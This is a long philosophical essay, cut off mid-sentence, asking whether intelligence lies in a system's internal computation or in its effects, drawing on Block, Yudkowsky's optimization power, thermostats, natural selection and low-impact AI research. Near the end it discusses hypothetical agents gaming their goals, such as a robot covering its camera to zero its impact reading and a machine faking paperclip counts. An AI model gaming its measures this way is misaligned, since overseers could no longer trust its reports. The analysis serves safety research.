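# Should a system be judged intelligent by its internal computation or by its effects on the world?

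## What it means to judge intelligence from the inside or from the outside

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a system is intelligent because of what goes on inside it or because of what it does. The two standards usually lead to the same judgment, but they can conflict. Suppose a driver asks two navigation devices for the quickest way to the station, and both show the same route. One device, the planner, compared possible routes on a map. The other used a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. Years ago, somebody wrote down the quickest route between every two addresses in town, and the device found the right row and copied it out. Are both devices intelligent, or only the planner?

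It is reasonable to answer that neither device is intelligent, since the word may be too strong for any dashboard device. The dispute is about whether one could be intelligent and the other not, even though they show the same route for every request. On the internal view this is possible, because whether a system is intelligent depends at least partly on the processing inside it. On the external view it is impossible, because whether a system is intelligent depends only on what it does or would do. Intelligence here means something like "the possession of thought or reason", as the philosopher Ned Block puts it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and not what we compare when we call one pupil more intelligent than another.

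Block's name for the internal view is psychologism, and he states it in about as strong a form as anyone could want. Take two systems that are exactly alike in everything they do, and in everything they would do if their inputs were different. Even so, he holds, one may be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, purely because of how each gets from input to output. (His own example is a machine that converses by looking up stored answers.)

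Block's version of the internal view rules out certain kinds of processing but doesn't require any one kind. To show that it isn't prejudiced in favour of minds like ours, he imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose psychology turns out to run on quite different principles. Refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". Other versions are more demanding and name the process that intelligence requires, usually search, which means generating or comparing possible courses of action and selecting one by a criterion. A person who thinks search is enough will call a system intelligent whether or not it changes anything outside itself.

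In the textbook account *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) take the external view. They contrast a fake tsunami, made with computer graphics, with an artificial but real one, made by exploding a bomb in the ocean. It is "arguable", they write, that nobody can fake intelligence, and they suggest this is because "acting intelligently is being intelligent". For them, the role of thought is to improve action. This view is appealing because a system affects others only through what it does. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, made a similar point about language. He argued that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as any human to an implicit grasp of what its sentences mean, however different its mechanism.

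### What counts as "what a system does"

The external view changes a good deal depending on what its defenders mean by "what a system does."

Judging a system from the outside might mean judging its actual behaviour, the outputs it has produced in response to its inputs. That standard is too easy to meet, because a few minutes of sensible replies are poor evidence that the next replies will be sensible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and replying with a stock question. The program takes about two hundred lines of code, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

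So careful defenders of the outside view usually mean behaviour across all possible inputs, which includes the routes the device would show for any request as well as those it has already shown. By this standard the planner and the list are equally intelligent, because the list has a route for every possible request.

Or they might mean effects, the difference a system's behaviour makes to its surroundings. Effects are distinct from behaviour, though Poole and Mackworth write as if they were the same, saying that agents (their word for anything that acts) with "the same effect in the world are equally good", and a little later that external behaviour defines intelligence. Their *Searching for Solutions* includes an example where the two differ. A route planner that sends many drivers down the same road may congest it. Each screen shows just what it would have shown a lone driver, but the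 result is a traffic jam. A planner can also behave perfectly and have no effect because its driver ignores it.

When describing a system's behaviour across all inputs, we also need to distinguish its dispositions, meaning what it would in fact do in given circumstances, from its capacities, meaning what it could do if its motives and its input and output channels allowed it. For example, suppose a woman who speaks fluent French has fallen out with her French in-laws and vowed to speak only English at their table. If someone asks her a question in French over dinner, she is disposed to answer in English, though she still has the capacity to answer in French. If she loses her voice the next day, her disposition changes again, because she now says nothing in any language, but her capacity stays the same.

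Block writes the difference out as two kinds of conditional:

- Disposition: if input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*.
- Capacity: if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*.

For the woman at dinner, *s* would include a willingness to speak French and a working voice. The external view does better when it defines intelligence by capacities, because intelligent people sulk, play dumb and fall ill, and a definition shouldn't count them as stupid when they do. Block builds the strongest version of this view in order to attack it. It defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because state *s* is inside the system, a reader may fairly wonder whether a view that mentions it is still external. Block allows it as a concession to the view's defenders. He adds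 that a behaviourist, who wants to define mental terms by behaviour alone, could describe *s* in physiological language without mentioning beliefs or desires.

### What intelligence is, and how anyone could tell

All of this concerns the constitutive question of what intelligence consists in. The evidential question is what observations justify calling a system intelligent. The two can have different answers, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from the rash even though the disease itself is a viral infection.

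The Turing test shows what happens when people confuse the two questions. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People who treat the test as evidence of intelligence can accept that a machine might pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason. If they instead define intelligence as passing, the test can't be wrong, and, as Block points out, it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent.

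A person can answer "inside" to the constitutive question and "outside" to the evidential one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, did so in *Defining intelligence* (1983). He wrote that an intelligent entity is good at understanding its situation, and that this understanding "may be demonstrated by successful action but isn't identical with it". He pointed out that physicists don't define the charmed quark by an experimental procedure either. Block also answers this way. He grants that people normally find out whether a system is intelligent by looking at its inputs and outputs, but insists that these can mislead.

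It is rarer, but also makes sense, to define intelligence by outward behavior and look for evidence of it inside the system. An engineer might think intelligence is nothing more than performance across all possible inputs. She can't try them all, so she reads the device's code to predict what it will do with requests that nobody has made yet.

A good answer to the question of what intelligence consists in may therefore not settle what counts as evidence of it, or vice versa. Even if behaviour is all we ever observe in other people, that is a fact about our evidence and doesn't show that intelligence consists in behaviour. The fact that behaviour sometimes misleads doesn't by itself show that intelligence consists in processing, because a small sample of behaviour can also mislead us about the rest of the behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* raises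 a further difficulty, which is whether deeds that indicate intelligence in humans also indicate it in machines.

### Search

To see what the planner did, suppose one road from home to the bridge takes 4 minutes and another from home to the market takes 2. The station is 3 minutes from the bridge and 7 minutes from the market. A one-way lane from the market to the bridge takes 1 minute.

The planner first generates the options, of which there are three:

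- home, bridge, station: 4 + 3 = 7 minutes
- home, market, station: 2 + 7 = 9 minutes
- home, market, lane, bridge, station: 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 minutes

Then it applies a criterion, here the fewest minutes, and selects the route through the lane. A different criterion may lead to a different selection from the same options. If the bridge charges a toll and the driver wants the cheapest trip, it selects the nine-minute route instead. Poole and Mackworth note that the "best" route can mean the shortest, the quickest or the one with the best overall trade-off, and that the last is hard to handle because people often can't say what trade-offs they would make.

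The planner does all this before the car moves. *Problem Solving as Search*, a newer edition of the chapter, describes search in this sense as "computation solely inside the agent" and contrasts it with a robot that looks for keys by lifting up cushions. This is why search appeals to people who judge intelligence by internal computation.

Checking three routes is easy, but longer plans are harder to check because the options multiply with each step. With 10 choices at each of 6 steps, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000 possible plans. In general, *B* choices at each of *D* steps give *B* to the power *D* plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would take one second to check all the six-step plans, almost three hours for the ten-step plans, and about three million years for the twenty-step plans.

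Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, explained intelligence in terms of search in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which recognises a solution. An unguided generator will produce wrong candidates for longer than anyone can wait, so the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential ...".

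Newell and Simon's example is school algebra. A student could solve 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15 by trying numbers until one works, or by subtracting 2*x* from both sides, subtracting 3 and dividing by 3 to get *x* = 4. The second method never branches, so *B* is 1, and 1 to any power is 1. From such cases they concluded that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving but that the amount of search doesn't measure the amount of intelligence, which they admitted sounds paradoxical. A system that knows enough goes more or less straight to the answer. This is a puzzle for anyone who equates intelligence with search, because the device with the list also goes straight to the answer.

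### How researchers have lined up

The best-known classification of views on this question within AI is in *What Is AI?*, the opening of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. They write that some researchers consider intelligence a property of internal thought processes, while others focus on behaviour, "an external characterization". Researchers also differ over whether to measure success against human performance or against rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing. Combining these two distinctions gives four approaches.

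| | Measured against humans | Measured against rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Reproduce the way people reason | Draw correct conclusions by logic or probability |
| **Acting** | Pass the Turing test | Act so as to get the best expected outcome |

The General Problem Solver, a program from around 1960, belongs in the top left box. Its makers compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems, because correct solutions alone didn't satisfy them. The approach in the bottom right box has dominated the field for most of its history. One reason, according to Russell and Norvig, is that correct inference is only one way of acting well. For example, pulling your hand off a hot stove by reflex works better than deliberating first.

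This doesn't quite establish the external view, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that all four answers define AI by what its researchers are trying to build. Someone can try to build systems that act well and still believe that intelligence is whatever inside those systems makes them able to do so.

Definitions of intelligence split the same way. In an older textbook, *Intelligence*, Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein judged that definitions differ most over whether they are "structural (internal)" or "contextual (external)". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI theorists Legg and Hutter, contains the largest sample, with 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

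Some AI researchers define intelligence from the outside. Ben Goertzel defines it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and David Fogel counts any system as intelligent if it generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. McCarthy leans towards the inside view with "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", as does Hideyuki Nakashima, who speaks of processing information properly. Psychologists are also divided. Lewis Terman defines intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", whereas Edwin Boring defines it as whatever intelligence tests measure, which treats evidence of intelligence as intelligence itself. L. L. Thurstone included both the capacity to try things out in imagination and the capacity to carry the result into overt behaviour.

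Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition relies most openly on search. They define intelligence as the power "to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what appears in advance, to observers, to be "an immense search space". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, picked this definition from the collection as about the closest to his own idea, which he wanted to express as a quantity. He dismissed the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". But Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition requires that the space look immense to observers and that the solution come fast, and it leaves open how the system finds that solution.

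Legg and Hutter condense the definitions they collected into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula. The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding, but they argue that both are implicit because an agent needs them to succeed in so many environments.

They also concede that it is hard to argue for any definition as the objectively correct one. Still, a definition can fail. Block remarks that if someone offered a definition of life without noticing that it made paper clips alive, one could refute it by pointing to the paper clips, without having a better definition.

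## Thermostats and natural selection: strong effects, little or no planning

A definition of intelligence shouldn't count thermostats as intelligent, but one based only on results might. A working thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter without ever comparing possible actions. Natural selection is a harder case, because it produced eyes, wings and the human brain, which no engineer can match, without planning any of them.

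### How small a target

Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure such results in *Optimization* (2008), a blog post he wrote because he expected people to ask what he meant by "intelligence". He describes optimization processes, which steer the future into a small region of outcomes that rank high in the process's own order of preference. His example is the making of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce a car, and many of those that did would produce one with a defect, such as a broken air conditioner. The designers therefore hit a tiny target, though not the best possible one, since some arrangements would be faster and safer. Yudkowsky says "process" partly to include natural selection, and partly because no single mind builds a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science.

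He also writes that he cares about results because, if an AI does something that wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone insists that the AI is mechanical and so "not really intelligent".

To measure optimization power, we need a ranking of the outcomes and a way of counting them. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and convert the resulting share into bits:

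optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight are at least that good. Each further bit halves the target, so a process with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million. Scores for independent feats add up. If you hit a one-in-four target and, separately, a one-in-eight target, the combined target is one in 32 and the score is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

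The score depends heavily on how we count outcomes. An exchange about *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) included an extreme case in which the outcomes are all the numbers from 0 to 1, with lower numbers better. Landing on 0.25 scores 2 bits, but landing on exactly 0 scores infinitely many. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

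In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he also writes that the bits measure how surprising an outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, so highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimization process. One of his readers pointed out an exception. If you know that any optimizer in the area would manage at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. To judge whether an optimizer was present, you therefore also need some idea of what it would have done.

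### The thermostat's score

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple thermostat. If you set it to 20 degrees, it turns the heat on when the room cools to 19 and off when the room reaches 21. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. Sutton (2001), in *Mind is About Information*, explains how one kind of thermostat works. The air temperature bends a piece of metal, which tips a small lump of mercury, which triggers the furnace.

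A simple thermostat compares the room's temperature with two limits. It doesn't compare plans, because it has only one response to cold and no information about what that response leads to. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would switch on the cooling when the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder.

To score the thermostat, divide the temperatures that the room might have without it into 32 equally likely bands, and suppose it keeps the room in the band its owner chose. Only one band in 32 is that good, so each reading is worth 5 bits. If the readings are independent, the bits add up:

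| Readings | Chance of doing as well by luck | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,100,000,000,000,000 | 50 |

An engineer who finds the best of a million bridge designs scores about 20 bits. The thermostat reaches the same score after four readings, and its total keeps growing, so over enough winters it exceeds the score for any achievement. Real readings aren't independent, since a room that is cold at two o'clock will probably still be cold at three. This slows the growth but doesn't limit the total.

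Scoring the thermostat per reading instead would keep its score at 5 bits. However, a thermostat with a finer thermometer that holds the room in one band out of 1,024 would score 10 bits per reading without doing any more planning. We would also have to decide what counts as one reading for the engineer.

We could credit the thermostat's designer instead, and Yudkowsky observes that people tend to judge this way. When an obvious program solves many problems, all its solutions together impress people no more than the writing of the program does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had to work out each game afresh, but its programmers' effort was one-time. This way of judging explains why thermostats don't impress us, but it doesn't lower their score. And if credit always passed from a system to whatever made it, natural selection would get the credit for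 everything people do.

Some people would include thermostats on a scale of intelligence. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition that covers everything from thermostats to the most sophisticated possible computer. That seems reasonable if the thermostat ranks at the bottom, but the raw score puts it at the top.

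### Natural selection

In natural selection, offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly because of copying errors in their genes, and the variants that help an animal reproduce become more common. An eye can begin as a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, which lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch sits in a shallow dip, shadows show where the light is coming from. A deeper pit with a narrow opening gives a rough image, and a clear covering that bulges slightly can start to act as a lens. Each stage has to be useful when it appears. Nothing in the process represents a finished eye, and a mutation that would be very useful in a thousand generations will probably disappear if it does harm now.

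Retention makes an enormous difference, as you can see by trying to get twenty coins to land heads. If you toss all twenty together and start again whenever one lands tails, you will need about a million rounds on average. If you leave the heads on the table and toss only the tails again, you will need about six. (The comparison flatters natural selection a little, because the coins have a fixed target and living things don't.)

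When Yudkowsky talks about improbable arrangements of atoms, someone in the audience usually asks whether he is making the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms won't produce a rabbit. He replies that creationists are right about that, but they overlook natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and discards others non-randomly.

Whether natural selection counts as search depends partly on how we define "search". It generates variants and sorts them by how well they reproduce. But it tests them as living organisms, so it is more like the robot that lifts cushions to look for keys than the planner that compares routes before the car moves. Its preferences are also implicit. We can usually treat it as if it ranked genes by how well they spread, but this sometimes fails. For example, one variant of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the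 first. Yudkowsky doesn't count such a cycle as optimization, because no ranking puts each variant above the one it displaces.

Natural selection is very powerful if we measure only its results. It produced butterflies, which engineers can't yet build. Yudkowsky still calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species to get this far, while human engineers are catching up fast with far less time and material.

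### Dividing by resources

He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits, and suggests measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. One reader of *Optimization* had complained that measuring results without counting attempts usually favours exhaustive search, which tries everything. Dividing by the number of tosses separates the two coin methods, which both end with twenty heads, worth 20 bits. Tossing only the tails again takes 40 individual tosses on average, which gives half a bit per toss. Starting over each time takes about 21 million, which gives roughly one bit per million tosses.

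Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that we should count lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. McCarthy also treated heavy computation as a bad sign. He writes in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a Q&A for laypeople, that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers haven't understood the mechanisms for doing the job efficiently.

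"Cross-domain" means a system can reach its goals through many different parts of the world. Yudkowsky's example is lighting a home. People used to make candles, and now they may drill miles into the ground for geothermal energy, a method no candle-maker knew existed.

The amended definition's requirements of efficiency and breadth deal with different cases. Efficiency counts against natural selection, which is wasteful but works in almost any domain where things reproduce. It counts little against the thermostat, which uses almost no energy itself. Including the furnace's fuel would make the thermostat look less efficient, but the same would be true of anyone else heating the room. The breadth requirement counts against the thermostat because it controls a single quantity in a single way.

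Dividing by resources, though, requires deciding what counts as a resource. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. The division is meant to answer him, because a billionaire who achieves the same as a pauper has spent more. But it also requires an exchange rate between joules, hours, dollars and gigabytes of memory. Without one, we can say that one system is more efficient than another only if it uses less of one resource and no more of any other. MIRI, which adopts the definition, calls it "still imprecise" and suggests averaging over a standard set of goals and environments, with a penalty for resources.

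MIRI also defends optimization power on the ground that it identifies intelligence with "externally measurable performance" and ignores how a system achieves it. This no longer holds once optimization power is divided by the resources used. If the town in the navigation example has 10,000 addresses, the device with the list needs about 100 million rows, one for each trip from one address to another. The planner needs a map and a little computing time. Both devices show the same route for every request, but they use different amounts of memory and computation, so the amended definition can rank one above the other, which the external view rules out.

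A defender could answer that drawing electricity and giving off heat are also things a system does, and that we can measure them without opening the case. If we count only resources of this kind, the definition stays external, although it now covers effects as well as answers. But Yudkowsky also counts memory and processing power, and an external meter doesn't show how much memory a device has. The amended definition is therefore external about success but partly internal about resources. Two systems that think in completely different ways still count as equally intelligent if they achieve the same things with the same resources. Block wouldn't accept this, since he objects to how some systems produce their answers, whatever resources they use.

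### Does a thermostat have a goal?

We got 5 bits by assuming that the thermostat prefers the band its owner chose, but it is the owner who wants a warm room. Hanson pointed out that unless we limit the preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences. For example, we could count a stone at the bottom of a hill as successful by assuming that it prefers to be there.

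McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", raises the same difficulty. The words "computational part" mean that a thermostat doesn't become more intelligent when its owner buys a bigger furnace. They also tie intelligence to a system's internal workings. McCarthy says that intelligence "involves mechanisms", though he admits that researchers can't yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. But the definition applies only to things that have goals.

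In 1979 McCarthy ascribed to a simple thermostat the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He was partly trying to provoke, but his serious point was that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the same three beliefs describe them all. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, called this his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers and said that he admired McCarthy's courage. McCarthy had claimed less than Searle's joke suggests. He wrote that the thermostat has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, that we needn't say it understands the concept "too cold", and that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them.

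The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this way of describing things into a general method, the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 16, you predict that the heat will come on, and you don't need to know whether the thermostat contains mercury.

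*The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) uses Dennett's idea to complete McCarthy's definition. Sutton holds that having a goal is a property of the relationship between a system and an observer, not really of the system itself. A system has a goal if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who does best to think of it as keeping the temperature constant, but not for a repairman, who needs to know about the mechanism. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that the computer is trying to beat him, while the programmer may predict its moves better from the code if the program doesn't look many moves ahead.

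Yudkowsky has a similar rule, that we should speak of optimization only if doing so lets us predict events with a shorter description than we would otherwise need. Under this rule, the stone doesn't count as an optimizer. Neither does a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any explanation that gives the coin a goal.

One objection is that this makes intelligence relative to the observer. If intelligence requires goals, and goals depend on the observer, the homeowner's thermostat loses whatever intelligence it had when she learns how it works. Its computation and its effects are unchanged, so neither the internal nor the external view can allow this. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance for human beings, because it could model our brains "like moving parts in a machine". On Sutton's definition, we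 would have no goals relative to such a mind, and therefore no intelligence.

Sutton might accept this, since he thinks the definition shouldn't be absolute. But the definition can be made less relative by specifying the observer. A star that is visible to the naked eye is still visible to the naked eye after you buy a telescope. Similarly, even the repairman can agree that someone who knows only the setting and the temperature can predict the thermostat by assuming it has a goal. We then have to choose a standard observer, however, and that choice largely decides the answer. The thermostat qualifies if we choose the homeowner but not if we choose the engineer.

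McCarthy's view of repairs also weakens Sutton's repairman example. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine could be especially useful when repairing it. When it got too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both thermostats were fine, and the cause was a stuck valve. He would even say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps the person who has to fix it. So someone who knows the mechanism can still talk about goals. McCarthy also notes that even with a complete listing of a program, simulating it might be a billion times too slow.

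In his 2001 essay, Sutton mentioned a test from the psychologist William James that depends less on the observer. An air bubble that rises through water into an upside-down jar stays trapped there. A frog may also get trapped for a while, but it keeps trying until it finds a way round the jar. James took varying the means to reach a fixed end as the mark of a mind, and we can check for this regardless of how much we know about frogs.

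The thermostat is about as poor as the bubble at switching to another means when one fails. When McCarthy's valve stuck, the controls had no other way to cool the upstairs. His household switched off the whole system, let the house cool down and then warmed both floors together. McCarthy remarks that the system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked the knowledge. Natural selection is much better at varying the means. When doctors use an antibiotic against bacteria, some strains evolve pumps that push the drug out, some evolve enzymes that break it down, and others change the part of the cell that the drug targets. If varying the means is enough for having a goal, natural selection has one, even though it has no foresight.

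## An agent that changes little and a sealed brick that changes nothing

Thermostats and natural selection get results with little or no planning. A system might also plan a great deal and change almost nothing. A commenter called Dmytry used cases like this to argue that intelligence is a matter of what happens inside a system. He was responding to *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

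The thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). (The post probably dates from early 2012, because its author refers to a Bostrom paper as accepted, and this one appeared in May.) One commenter made the same point by asking how good a chess computer would have to be before it started trying to feed the hungry.

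### A quarrel about a name

A commenter called cousin_it described a recurring conversation. Somebody would say that a smart AI could surely tell right from wrong. Cousin_it would ask them to imagine a machine that looks at every possible action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. They would reply that such a machine wasn't truly intelligent, and cousin_it would answer that the definition didn't matter, since the machine could still ruin the world. Other readers then proposed new names for AI, including "outcome pump" and Paul Crowley's "a really powerful optimization process".

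Dmytry objected that this second name fits the AI that people fear and hardly anything else, because it implies a strong effect on the environment and a result fixed in advance. Mankind doesn't fit, he wrote, because the ancient Egyptians couldn't have said what we are all working towards. Programs that design circuits or aircraft wings don't fit either, because they don't act on the environment.

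Dmytry's wing designer runs inside an airflow simulator. It tries an enormous number of shapes and finds the one that performs best in the simulation, without building any wings. Dmytry thought that people heard "it optimizes wings" and pictured a machine that tries to improve real wings. That machine is much harder to build. It would need a model of the world, a way to connect the model's symbols to real things, a search inside the model, and a way to get the wing made.

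The wing designer example is a good argument against judging intelligence by effects but a weak one against judging it by behaviour, because a program that produces an excellent wing design has performed very well, as has the route planner whose driver ignores it.

We can turn cousin_it's paperclip machine into a similar case by cutting a wire. Cousin_it explained that the program only tries one number after another until it finds one that satisfies certain constraints, then writes it down and halts. The machine makes paperclips because a wire connects the place where the program writes the number to some machinery. If we cut the wire, the program does the same search and finds the same number, but nothing happens. It would be odd to say that this made the program stupid, just as it would be odd to say that losing her voice made the French speaker stupid.

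Judging by effects also gives odd results for people. In the same thread, one commenter noted that Jesus could be called the most intelligent person ever, because he exerted the most "optimization pressure" on the world. Another objected that Paul of Tarsus was responsible for most of that effect. A third suggested dividing the credit by asking what Paul would have done without Jesus's teaching. The more differently Paul would have acted, the more pressure Jesus exerted. That seems a sensible way to measure influence, but it makes a person's intelligence depend on who happens to be listening, which is strange.

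A commenter then asked Dmytry what you should look for in the observable behaviour of a system you come across to decide whether it is intelligent. The system could be mould in the fridge, the neighbour's child, a pile of rocks, a computer program or something on an alien planet.

Dmytry answered that if X optimizes something very powerfully, it might be intelligent, or it might be a thermostat with a strong heater and cooler. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which means choosing a course of action from a giant space of possible ones by some criterion, "where normally there is no obvious polynomial time solution".

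That last clause excludes problems with a reliable shortcut. A method runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Finding the quickest route to the station is such a problem, because Dijkstra found a method in the 1950s that doesn't check every route. But 20 parcels can be delivered in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and nobody knows a method that is sure to find the best one and stays fast as the number of parcels grows. So if Dmytry's definition is taken literally, the navigation device that plans routes has little intelligence, even though it searches.

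The definition doesn't mention effects. Dmytry remarked that most intelligent people use their intelligence on something very silly most of the time, in some cases an unfalsifiable theory about a dragon in their garage.

The two commenters never understood each other, and the difference between the constitutive and evidential questions helps explain why. One asked what would count as evidence that X is intelligent, and the other, Dmytry, replied by saying what intelligence is. The first commenter tried to restate Dmytry's position and asked if the summary was right. Dmytry suspected a debating trick, and the first commenter got irritated and left the conversation.

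### Searching more and changing less

Dmytry had already made a better argument than the one about the wing designer. It concerns an agent whose goals include leaving things as they would have been without it. A smarter version of this agent searches more possible plans, so it finds ones that do the job with less disturbance. The two versions could run the same algorithm on processors of different speeds, and the faster one might visibly "optimize" its surroundings less.

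According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If so, a very intelligent agent could have the goal of leaving the world alone, and it would then change very little.

Suppose two gardening robots have to clear a blocked drain. Both score each plan by its benefit minus its impact on the garden. The slow robot has time to examine 100 plans, and the best one it finds is to dig a trench across the lawn and open the pipe. The fast robot examines 10,000 plans and finds a way to push a rod in through an old hatch.

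| | Plans examined | Benefit | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robot (trench) | 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast robot (rod) | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Both robots clear the drain, but the better searcher changes less. If we measured intelligence by the size of the change, we would rank the slow robot higher.

Does this refute the external view? It refutes only the version that measures how much a system changes. Optimization power, which counts how few outcomes are at least as good by the system's own preferences, gives the right ranking. Suppose that each robot draws its plans at random from the same huge pool. The best of 100 random plans will typically be in about the top hundredth of the pool, and the best of 10,000 will be in about the top ten-thousandth. In bits:

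- slow robot: −log₂ (1/100) ≈ 6.6
- fast robot: −log₂ (1/10,000) ≈ 13.3

The fast robot's score is twice as high. We judged only how good its result was by its own standard and gave it no credit for its plans.

But to do this, we had to know the standard. An onlooker who thinks the robots care only about the drain will call it a draw, because both drains are clear, while one who thinks they enjoy digging will say the slow robot won. A defender of the external view might reply that we can learn the robots' preferences by watching them do enough jobs. A robot that keeps finding the least destructive way to unblock drains, prune trees and move bees probably isn't doing so by accident. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the robots' dispositions, and a single result would not be enough to reveal them.

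Dmytry raised a further problem with preferences in an argument with cousin_it. He thought designers of practical AI define its goals over the machine's internal representations rather than over the world. Such a machine, asked to make paperclips, might put one paperclip in a mirrored box and announce that it had made infinitely many. The fast robot might similarly cover its camera, so that its impact reading fell to zero, and then dig the trench anyway. Cousin_it replied that a program needn't cheat this way. If it is looking for a number that satisfies an equation, a number that would cause somebody to rewrite the equation is still the wrong answer. They didn't settle the argument, but the score for the robot that covers its camera depends on which of them has described it correctly. The robot has done very well if it prefers a low reading but has failed if it prefers an undamaged lawn.

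Nor does more search always mean less change. Suppose the owner loves the lawn and multiplies every impact by a weight before subtracting it. Either robot can also do nothing, which scores 0. If these plans are still the best that each robot has found, apart from doing nothing, the results are:

| Weight on impact | Slow robot | Fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6, so it digs | 10 − 1 = 9, so it uses the rod |
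| 3 | 10 − 12 = −2, so it does nothing | 10 − 3 = 7, so it uses the rod |
| 11 | 10 − 44 = −34, so it does nothing | 10 − 11 = −1, so it does nothing |

With a weight of 3, the fast robot, which is the better searcher, changes more because only it has found a plan worth carrying out. We therefore can't rank the robots by how much they change or by how little.

### How researchers define low impact

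Engineers have a practical reason to want such agents. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it is easy to reward a machine for making a widget but hard to list everything it shouldn't break on the way. A general penalty for impact would save designers from writing that list.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein explored this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). According to the survey in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), such work usually starts from a baseline, often what would happen if the agent took no action, and penalizes departures from it. The baseline is used to measure how much the agent has changed the world, not how well it has done, and these two quantities differed for the gardening robots.

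Alexander Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, measures impact in an unexpected way. The designer gives the agent its main reward and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well it could achieve it if it did nothing. The more these estimates differ, the larger the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the rule as

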